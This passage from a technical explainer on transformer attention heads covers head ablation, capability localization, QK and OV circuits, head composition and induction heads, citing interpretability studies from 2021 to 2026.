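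This may also help explain why removing a head sometimes improves a score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for such heads and found small combinations whose removal improved language models' performance on a particular task. They also proved that, in a simplified attention model learning two conflicting tasks, training concentrates the conflicting information in particular heads. Removing those heads improves performance on one task and harms it on the other, even though training had reached the best possible compromise between them.

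### How few heads a capability depends on

More recent work asks which heads a chosen ability cannot do without. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied six Llama and Qwen models from 2024. Testing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B separately, and repeating the search to choose five, would take 5,120 evaluations. Instead, they switched off a different random subset of heads in each of $M$ runs, often as few as 100, and estimated the effect of each head from the results:

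$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

$y$ lists the accuracy in each run, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy. The matrix $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a run switched off a head, and $x$ holds the estimated effects. The first term favours effects that add up to the observed accuracies, and the second pushes most of them to zero. Bair and colleagues then removed the five heads with the most negative estimates. They chose a separate set for GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems, and for MBPP, which consists of short programming tasks. The table gives the resulting drops in accuracy in percentage points.

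| Model | Heads | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on general tests without the maths heads | Loss on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the loss in maths performance. Earlier research found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Bair and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate abilities more, but the loss in maths performance doesn't rise steadily with size, and the largest Qwen model lost the least of the three.

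The losses on general tests were small partly because the researchers excluded "universal" heads, which affected many tasks at once. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 81.3 points in maths and 37.9 on the general tests. The method also assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which isn't true of heads that duplicate each other.

The five heads are necessary for good performance but far from sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the models did poorly. A model can also depend on a head to handle a test's format rather than its subject. In the two smallest Llama models, removing one head reduced scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to about the level of guessing but had little effect on scores on other language tests.

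Other abilities depend on many more heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports experiments on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads help a model predict a block of random tokens when the block appears a second time. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, eliminating 97.1% of it required removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads. An equally large group drawn from the remaining heads accounted for only 2.9%, so the number of heads removed does not explain the result by itself.

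Some heads matter more for one language than for others. *Focusing on Language* (2025) describes a method for scoring each head's importance to a given language. The researchers selected the top 2% for each language, leaving out heads important to languages in general. Switching off the selected heads raised perplexity in that language more than switching off random heads did.

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, tested heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of Aya-23 8B, a model for 23 languages, using the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only one language, some both and some neither. With 500 questions, small differences could be due to chance. Naufil adds that heads with no effect in either language might serve an untested language, such as Japanese, or respond to patterns absent from the questions.

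## How heads in different layers work together (2021)

Ablation shows how much worse a model performs without a head, but not what information that head passes to other heads. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to work this out from the model's matrices, much as a programmer reverse-engineers a compiled program. They started with transformers that have at most two layers and no MLPs, because such a model's output can be written as a sum of separate terms.

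### The residual stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream, the running sum of a token's starting vector and all later additions, as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing, and components in different layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. A head in layer 20 can therefore use what a head in layer 3 wrote, even if no layer between them used it. Multiplying the matrix that the earlier head uses to write by one that the later head uses to read shows how strongly the two are connected.

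Each head uses only a small part of the stream. In a 768-dimensional stream, a 64-dimensional head can write to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and its query, key and value matrices can each read from a subspace of at most 64. Two heads might not interact at all. For example, if one head writes only to the first two entries of a four-number stream and a later head reads only the last two, removing the first head doesn't change the later head's queries, keys or values. In real models, these subspaces usually don't line up with individual entries. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single entry need not mean anything.

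Whatever a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. If a head adds (0, 3, 0, 0), a later component must add (0, −3, 0, 0) to remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons (the individual numbers in an MLP's wide middle step) cancel earlier output this way. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back roughly the negative of what they read. Such clearing might be useful because the stream has limited room for results. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

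### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The equations for a head use four matrices, but these always occur in two pairs. Substituting the definitions of the query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

and substituting the definition of the value into the output gives

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

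$W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from a token and how it writes the copied information. Software keeps the four small matrices because multiplying by them gives the same result with less computation.

$W_{OV}$ does not appear in the formula for the score, and $W_{QK}$ does not appear in $x_j W_{OV}$, the vector that token $j$ provides, so we can study the two matrices separately. In the earlier worked example, doubling $W_{OV}$ would double the head's output without changing the weights for "it". Changing $W_{QK}$ would change the weights but not the vector that "chicken" provides.

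Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining the model running twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model without MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the second run only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The logits are therefore a sum of contributions from each token, and each contribution can be calculated separately.

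### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers takes a token's vector from the vocabulary table and multiplies it by the output matrix, $W_U$, to get the logits. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each possible next token follows that one. For example, it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this direct path from the starting vector to the logits.

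With one attention layer, the logits at token $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = x_i W_U + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}^h W_U$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path, and there is one more term for each head. Elhage and colleagues call this method path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum of routes from the input tokens to the logits.

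Each head's term involves three tokens: an earlier one (the source), the current one, and a candidate for the next. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. One of their examples is "keep … in mind". When the current token is "in", the QK circuit gives weight to an earlier "keep", and the OV circuit raises the logit of "mind". Multiplying each circuit by the vocabulary matrices gives two tables. The first has an entry for every pair of current and source tokens, and the second has an entry for every pair of source and next tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

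Using two tables for three tokens causes errors. If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", then "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely, whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models.

Most heads in these models mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the logit of that same token. In one model, this seemed true of 10 of the 12 heads. The researchers looked for copying in the eigenvalues of the source-to-next table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The researchers considered mostly positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a head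 whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to. One kind of copying involved names that are usually a single token with a space in front, such as " Ralph". Without the space, the name splits into "R" and "alph". A head that did this kind of copying attended from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

A list of skip-trigrams doesn't fully describe a one-layer model, because softmax makes each source token's weight depend on the scores of the others. If "keep" has a scaled score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, "keep" gets a weight of 0.67. Adding a token with a score of 6 cuts this weight to 0.05, and the "keep … in mind" rule then has almost no effect. A head can therefore switch off some of its rules in particular texts, which the entries for "keep" alone would not show. Elhage and colleagues mention the role of the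 other tokens in a footnote.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a one-layer model that learned to do more than apply simple skip-trigrams. From a sequence such as "John Mary Mary", the model had to predict the name that occurs only once. Skip-trigrams that ignore position cannot do this, because if each "Mary" adds a fixed amount to the logit for "Mary", a positive amount favours the repeated name and a negative amount favours names that are not in the sequence. A model with two heads got every sequence right, although there were only 60 and it had trained on all of them. One head raised the logits of both names. The other, roughly speaking, raised the correct name's logit and lowered the wrong name's, so the two heads' contributions to the wrong name nearly cancelled. The model relied partly on position,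 and a version trained without position vectors reached only about 70% accuracy.

### Three kinds of composition

In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head can use the outputs of first-layer heads in its query, its key or its value, and each has a different effect.

In query composition, an earlier head's output changes the query that a later head computes for the current token. For example, in the text "*Poulet* and *pollo* both mean chicken. The French word is", a first-layer head at "is" could attend to "French" and add this information to the vector for "is". A second-layer head could then compute a query for French words and attend to "*poulet*". If the text had "Spanish" instead of "French", the same second-layer head could attend to "*pollo*".

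In key composition, a head in an earlier layer changes the keys that a later head compares with its queries. In "The old chicken chased the young chicken", suppose the vector entries stand for "chicken", "old" and "young", so both occurrences of "chicken" start as (1, 0, 0). A first-layer head then adds the preceding adjective's vector with a weight of 0.8 and the noun's own vector with a weight of 0.2. The two vectors become (1.2, 0.8, 0) and (1.2, 0, 0.8). In the next layer, a later token might have the query (0, 2, 0), which matches "old". If the keys equal these vectors, and we skip the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are 1.6 and 0. If we consider only these two tokens, the old chicken gets a weight of 0.83. Without the first-layer head, both scores would be 0 and each chicken would get half the weight. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on key composition.

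In value composition, a later head passes on information that an earlier head brought to a token. In the two-layer example above, information from "old" reached "it" through "chicken", with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Query and key composition change the attention pattern of the later head. To see how, split each vector into $e$, the part that a particular first-layer head added, and $r$, the rest. As *The Communication Map of a Transformer* sets out, the later head's score then has four terms:

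$$\sqrt{d_k}\, s_{ij} = r_i W_{QK} r_j^{\top} + e_i W_{QK} r_j^{\top} + r_i W_{QK} e_j^{\top} + e_i W_{QK} e_j^{\top}$$

The first term does not involve the first-layer head. In the second term, the head contributes to the query (query composition). In the third, it contributes to the key (key composition), and in the fourth, to both. The sum goes through softmax, so each term's effect on the attention weights depends on the other terms and on the scores of all the other tokens.

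Value composition leaves the later head's pattern unchanged. If the patterns are held fixed, two heads linked in this way act like one head that moves information directly from the first token to the last. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its pattern and OV circuit are the products of those of the two real heads:

$$\alpha^{\text{virtual}}_{ij} = \sum_m \alpha^{(2)}_{im}\, \alpha^{(1)}_{mj}, \qquad W_{OV}^{\text{virtual}} = W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)}$$

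$m$ runs over the tokens that the information could have passed through. The virtual head's weights also sum to one for each token. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause and another that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

An attention pattern can be misleading when heads compose. If a head acts alone, its pattern shows which tokens' starting vectors it mixes, and its OV circuit shows the effect on the logits. But if a head only attends to the previous token, its pattern doesn't show that later heads may use its output to determine which tokens they attend to.

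### Counting the paths

Take a model with two attention layers of 12 heads each and no MLPs. Stack the starting vectors of all the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X_0$, and let $A^h$ be the attention pattern of head $h$. After the first layer, the stream is

$$X_1 = X_0 + \sum_h A^h X_0 W_{OV}^h$$

The second layer adds $\sum_g A^g X_1 W_{OV}^g$, where $g$ runs over its 12 heads. Replacing $X_1$ with the expression above gives

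$$X_2 = X_0 + \sum_h A^h X_0 W_{OV}^h + \sum_g A^g X_0 W_{OV}^g + \sum_g \sum_h A^g A^h X_0 W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$$

Multiplying by $W_U$ turns every term into a contribution to the logits.

| Path from the starting vectors to the logits | Number |
|---|---|
| Direct, through no head | 1 |
| Through one first-layer head | 12 |
| Through one second-layer head | 12 |
| Through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head (virtual heads) | 144 |
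| Total | 169 |

The total is 13 × 13, because at each layer a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer. The count treats the attention patterns as given, so query and key composition add no paths, though they help determine the patterns $A^g$. The score of each second-layer head can be expanded in the same way into another 169 terms, from 13 sources for the query and 13 for the key.

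The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 attention layers of 12 heads each would have $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. That model would have 9,504 virtual heads made of just two real heads, and a model with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads would have about 42 million. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in large models, perhaps for small jobs that don't need a full head's capacity, such as passing on the tense of a text.

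### What the two-layer model used

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues computed a score for each pair of heads in different layers:

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} M \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F\, \lVert M \rVert_F}$$

The matrix $M$ belongs to the later head and is $W_{QK}$ for query composition, $W_{QK}^\top$ for key composition and $W_{OV}$ for value composition. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes to.

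"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported only one significant form of composition in the two-layer model it examined, which was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. Most other heads seemed to work alone, like extra skip-trigram heads.

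They later corrected the diagram on which this was based. Their software had used a shortcut for rearranging matrix products that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. As a result, the diagram highlighted the composition that induction heads need and filtered out other kinds. The corrected version still shows the importance of key composition with the previous-token head, but the model has more composition than they first thought. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

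The researchers also tested the virtual heads together, since 144 small contributions might add up to a large one. They first ran the model normally and saved its attention patterns. In a second run, they reused these patterns and saved every head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path. In a third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. No other head had changed the vectors that produced these outputs, so this run included the direct path and the 24 single-head paths but no virtual heads. The difference in prediction error between this run and the full model showed that the 144 virtual heads had a small combined effect. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most. The saved patterns still included the effects of query and key composition, so the result applies only to value composition.

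### Composition in other models

Other small models rely on different kinds of composition. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to find the unrepeated name. Removing the first head's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the value by about 93%, and removing it from the key by about 27%. *What needs to go right for an induction head? (2024)* describes another two-layer model where one first-layer head had a clear effect through value composition. The weak virtual heads in Elhage and colleagues' model are therefore not a general property of two-layer transformers.

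In larger models, the composition score can miss real connections. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction of the stream and writes to one direction. For query and value composition, one or two parts scored much higher than the rest. In one head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's parts.

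That head helps the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". It writes a signal that a later head uses in its query, which makes the later head attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Removing the highest-scoring part from one such head generally reduced the later head's preference for "Mary" by 7% to 14%. This suggests that heads can pass on an important signal through very few dimensions. A score for the whole head averages those dimensions with all the others. Merullo and colleagues found no similarly narrow channel for key composition.

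*The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends the score to every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares each pair's score with the score expected if the directions one head writes and the other reads were randomly oriented. In that case, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below this level in two of the models.

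| Kind of composition | GPT-2 small: above | GPT-2 small: below | Pythia-6.9B: above | Pythia-6.9B: below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

In all seven models, more pairs of heads scored below chance than above it for value composition, and nobody knows why. Nearly all pairs were at the chance level before training, so training produced both the scores above chance and those below it. In two Pythia models, many query and key scores rose above chance within the first thousand training steps, and scores below chance appeared later.

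These scores pick out some known connections. In GPT-2 small, the head with the highest key-composition score for each of the five induction heads was a known previous-token head. But the scores describe only which connections the weights allow. A pair of heads can have a high score and still exchange little information on real text. Merullo and colleagues found that a pair with a low overall score can be strongly connected in one or two dimensions.

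### What the framework leaves out

The full path expansion works only without MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP of the 2017 design replaces negative numbers with zero, so its response to two heads' outputs together is generally not the sum of its responses to each, and the terms can't be separated. Elhage and colleagues considered this the main weakness of their work. Full models still have paths that bypass the MLPs, because the residual stream carries each head's output past them, and the researchers found some circuits in these models made only of attention heads.

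The analysis also leaves out normalisation. Most of it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, but normalisation also divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector's own entries. This rescales every term in the vector, so paths through different layers are hard to compare. The models were small, typically with 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. They added position vectors only when computing queries and keys, which kept position out of the residual stream.

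### The same circuits in terms of features

In 2021, the team had no good way to find features, the directions in a model's vectors that represent recognisable properties of the text, so they used eigenvalues and vocabulary tables instead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the original researchers, restated the framework in terms of features. If X is a feature for some property of the current token, prev(X) means that the previous token had that property, and say(X) makes the model more likely to produce a token that has it.

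A copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X). A previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X), so the token after "old" carries the feature prev(old). In key composition, a later head's QK circuit can then match X in the query with prev(X) in the key. This description also explains why the eigenvalue test for copying worked. In a small model, the vocabulary table roughly supplies the X directions and the output matrix roughly supplies the say(X) directions, so the large positive entries in a copying head's table are where the input and output tokens are the same. Anthropic published this restatement as informal notes, which describe what such circuits should look like but don't measure how closely real heads fit.

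## Induction heads: a two-layer look-up that continues patterns (2021 to 2026)

When "Mr" appears again in a story that has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley". It finds "Dursley" through key composition with a head in an earlier layer.

### "Mr Dursley", position by position

Elhage and colleagues illustrated induction heads with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. For a shorter example, take the text "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr" and treat "Dursley" as one token, although real models split it into several. The look-up has four steps:

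1. The QK circuit of a first-layer head makes each token attend to the one before it, so "Dursley" attends to "Mr".
2. The OV circuit of that head writes a mark meaning "preceded by Mr" into the residual stream at "Dursley". The vector there now represents both the word and its predecessor.
3. The QK circuit of the induction head, in the second layer, computes a query from the second "Mr" that matches the mark "preceded by Mr". The head therefore attends to "Dursley".
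4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies "Dursley" to the position of the second "Mr", which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

The table shows the induction head's weights at the second "Mr" if a matching mark gives a scaled score of 5 and everything else gives 0.

| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | 0 | 0.007 |
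| 2 | Dursley | preceded by "Mr" | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | smiled | preceded by "Dursley" | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | . | preceded by "smiled" | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | Mr | preceded by "." | 0 | 0.007 |

Step 3 does not depend on the word "Dursley". If the text began with "Mr Potter", position 2 would get the same weight, and the head would copy "Potter". When the current token has not occurred before, no mark matches. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token and contributed almost nothing.

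A copying head in a one-layer model can also raise the logit of "Dursley" after "Mr", but only because its matrices store the fact that surnames tend to follow "Mr", so it would favour any surname in the text. An induction head doesn't need that stored fact because it uses what followed "Mr" earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

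The mechanism needs two layers because a head's score for a pair of tokens depends only on the vectors at those two positions. In the first layer, the vector for "Dursley" is the same whether "Mr" or "Mrs" comes before it, so no first-layer head at the second "Mr" can pick out "Dursley" by its predecessor. Another head has to write the mark first. (A later section describes a proof that one layer of limited size is not enough.)

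Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends from the second "Mr" to the first and copies the first one's position, 1. The induction head then turns that position into a query for position 2. This version uses query composition and works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream.

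In a comment published with that paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how much the simple account explains. Scherlis replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the first head's benefit. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65%. Adding matches on the two preceding tokens preserved another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's benefit unexplained.

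### A sudden change early in training

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads from their weight matrices, which is much harder in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on repeated random text. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. To measure the attention, they generated 25 random tokens and repeated the block four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from each repeated token to the tokens that followed it in earlier blocks.

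They followed this score through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also measured how much the models gained from context by taking the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, measured in nats.

In models with at least two layers, both measures rose abruptly in the same period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The gain from context increased from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct 500th token gets about 1.5 times the probability of the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. The change caused a visible bump in the overall training loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little from context and had no bump.

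The predictions that changed were the ones induction heads should affect. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the models became better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", which had occurred earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes can happen together without one causing the other. Perhaps models learn to combine heads across layers at this point, and this produces induction heads along with other, more important mechanisms. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

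$$k_j' = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The key for "Dursley" can then include part of the key for "Mr", so a single layer can do the whole look-up. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden gain from context, which they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment supports the idea that induction is the simplest mechanism that produces the gain, but it can't rule out that large models also rely on other mechanisms.

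### Ablations in small and larger models

Olsson and colleagues had direct causal evidence only for models of up to six layers. They removed heads one at a time while holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed. In models without MLPs, almost all the gain from context came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced the gain. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads produce most of the gain, because the effects of separate heads need not add up in models with MLPs.

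For most other heads, removing the head increased the measured gain, probably because the model then predicts worse from other information, which leaves more for the context to contribute. The measure compares two losses, so it can rise when a model gets worse.

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model from training, so two changes that seemed simultaneous could have happened at different points. Their case for these models rested mainly on correlation and on the resemblance to small ones, and they called it preliminary and indirect.

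One of their results already suggested that the measure was incomplete. The gain between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage over small models arose in the first ten tokens, which this comparison does not capture.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, extended the ablations to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token. Each test sequence of random tokens contained a pair, A B, and later A alone, after which the model had to predict B. In every model, removing a particular group of three to six heads damaged performance far more than removing random heads from the same layers. In the three largest models, the induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training,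 which agrees with Olsson and colleagues.

However, these three models predicted B correctly in only 1.0% to 4.8% of cases even with all their heads, so the ablations removed an ability the models barely had. The circuits were also small compared with the 443 heads that researchers had to remove from Pythia-2.8B in the earlier experiment. That experiment repeated a whole block of tokens, which gives a model many more cues than a single pair and may involve many more heads.

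### Learning a task from examples

The term in-context learning has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the general fall in loss as a text gets longer. More often, it means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model can answer "Lima", which copying alone cannot produce because the word does not occur in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) studied heads that carry information about such a task. They averaged the outputs of these heads over many prompts for the same task to get a function vector. Adding the vector for "name the capital" to the model's computation tends to make the model perform the task even on a prompt without examples.

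In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the heads with the largest effect attended to the answers in the examples, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". An induction head would also attend there, because each answer follows an earlier colon. But several of these heads did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so they overlapped only partly with the induction heads.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. To score a head as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts with the correct answers, and measured how much more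 probable the right answer became.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. The function-vector heads were generally in slightly later layers.

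Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, which matters when interpreting ablations. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which did more damage than removing random heads.

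They then repeated the test but left the top function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they instead kept the top induction heads and removed function-vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

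The results were reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 evidence linking induction heads to lower loss in longer texts therefore still holds, but it does not show that these heads explain how larger models learn tasks from examples.

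Induction may still help models acquire that ability. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is easier to learn and helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### Matching sounds and copying meanings

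Both the match and the copy can be less literal than in the "Mr Dursley" example. Olsson and colleagues tested a head in their 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon of a new line, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the answers of earlier lines in the same category, even when a line in a different category shared one of the words. It also scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens, so it was an induction head by their definition. They could not work out from its matrices how it matched categories.

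Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced such a match in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows what a head attends to across many texts. In one text, a line ended with "dream" and a later line with "gleam". One head attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so the head could not be matching a repeated word.

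To explain the match, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query token and one at the key token. In literal induction, the strongest pair would be "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". Here the head was matching a rhyme, because "gleam" had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the line break had a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The line break has no sound, so earlier parts of the model must have brought information about "dream" to that position, much as an earlier head brings "Mr" to "Dursley".

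The copying step worked as it does in literal induction, and only the match in step 3 above was more abstract. The strongest feature the head read was "the current token is a line break", and the strongest one it wrote was "say a line break", so it made a line break more likely after "gleam". It did not make a rhyming word more likely, since "gleam" was already in the text.

The analysis covers one pair of positions in one text. The same head also performs ordinary induction, for example by attending from "'m" in "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads in the model's early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. The usual scores count only matches between identical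 tokens, so they can miss the heads that match loosely.

Other heads may also copy less literally. Olsson and colleagues found a head that, when given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation should come next. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1, while a head that copied literally scored 0.89 for copying. The translation head did not always raise the logit of the translated word directly, and they guessed that later layers completed the translation.

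*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguished token induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word even if it has several tokens. Concept heads mattered for translating words, and token heads for repeating nonsense. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models tended to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

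### Moving the circuit to another model

If an induction circuit works for any pair of tokens, it should still be useful after a change of vocabulary. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Reset*, using models with 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained a model on one collection of text, replaced its tokenizer, vocabulary table and output matrix, and then trained it on new English text. The new table started with random vectors, so nothing tied to particular words remained from the first training.

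After 10 million words of the second training, the best models first trained on English had 45% lower perplexity than models that started from random matrices. The reductions were 35% for German and 37% for Turkish, so most of the benefit did not depend on the first language being English. The models also kept their induction heads in nearly the same places. Three runs that continued from the same English-trained model had three induction heads in common, while three runs that started from the same random matrices had none in common.

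Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the English-trained model into a model with random weights. The circuit heads in the table are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. The percentages are the share of the trained model's benefit that remained after 30 million words of the second training.

| Starting point | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer copied | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads copied | 37% |
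| First layer and six circuit heads copied | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand, nothing copied | 102% |

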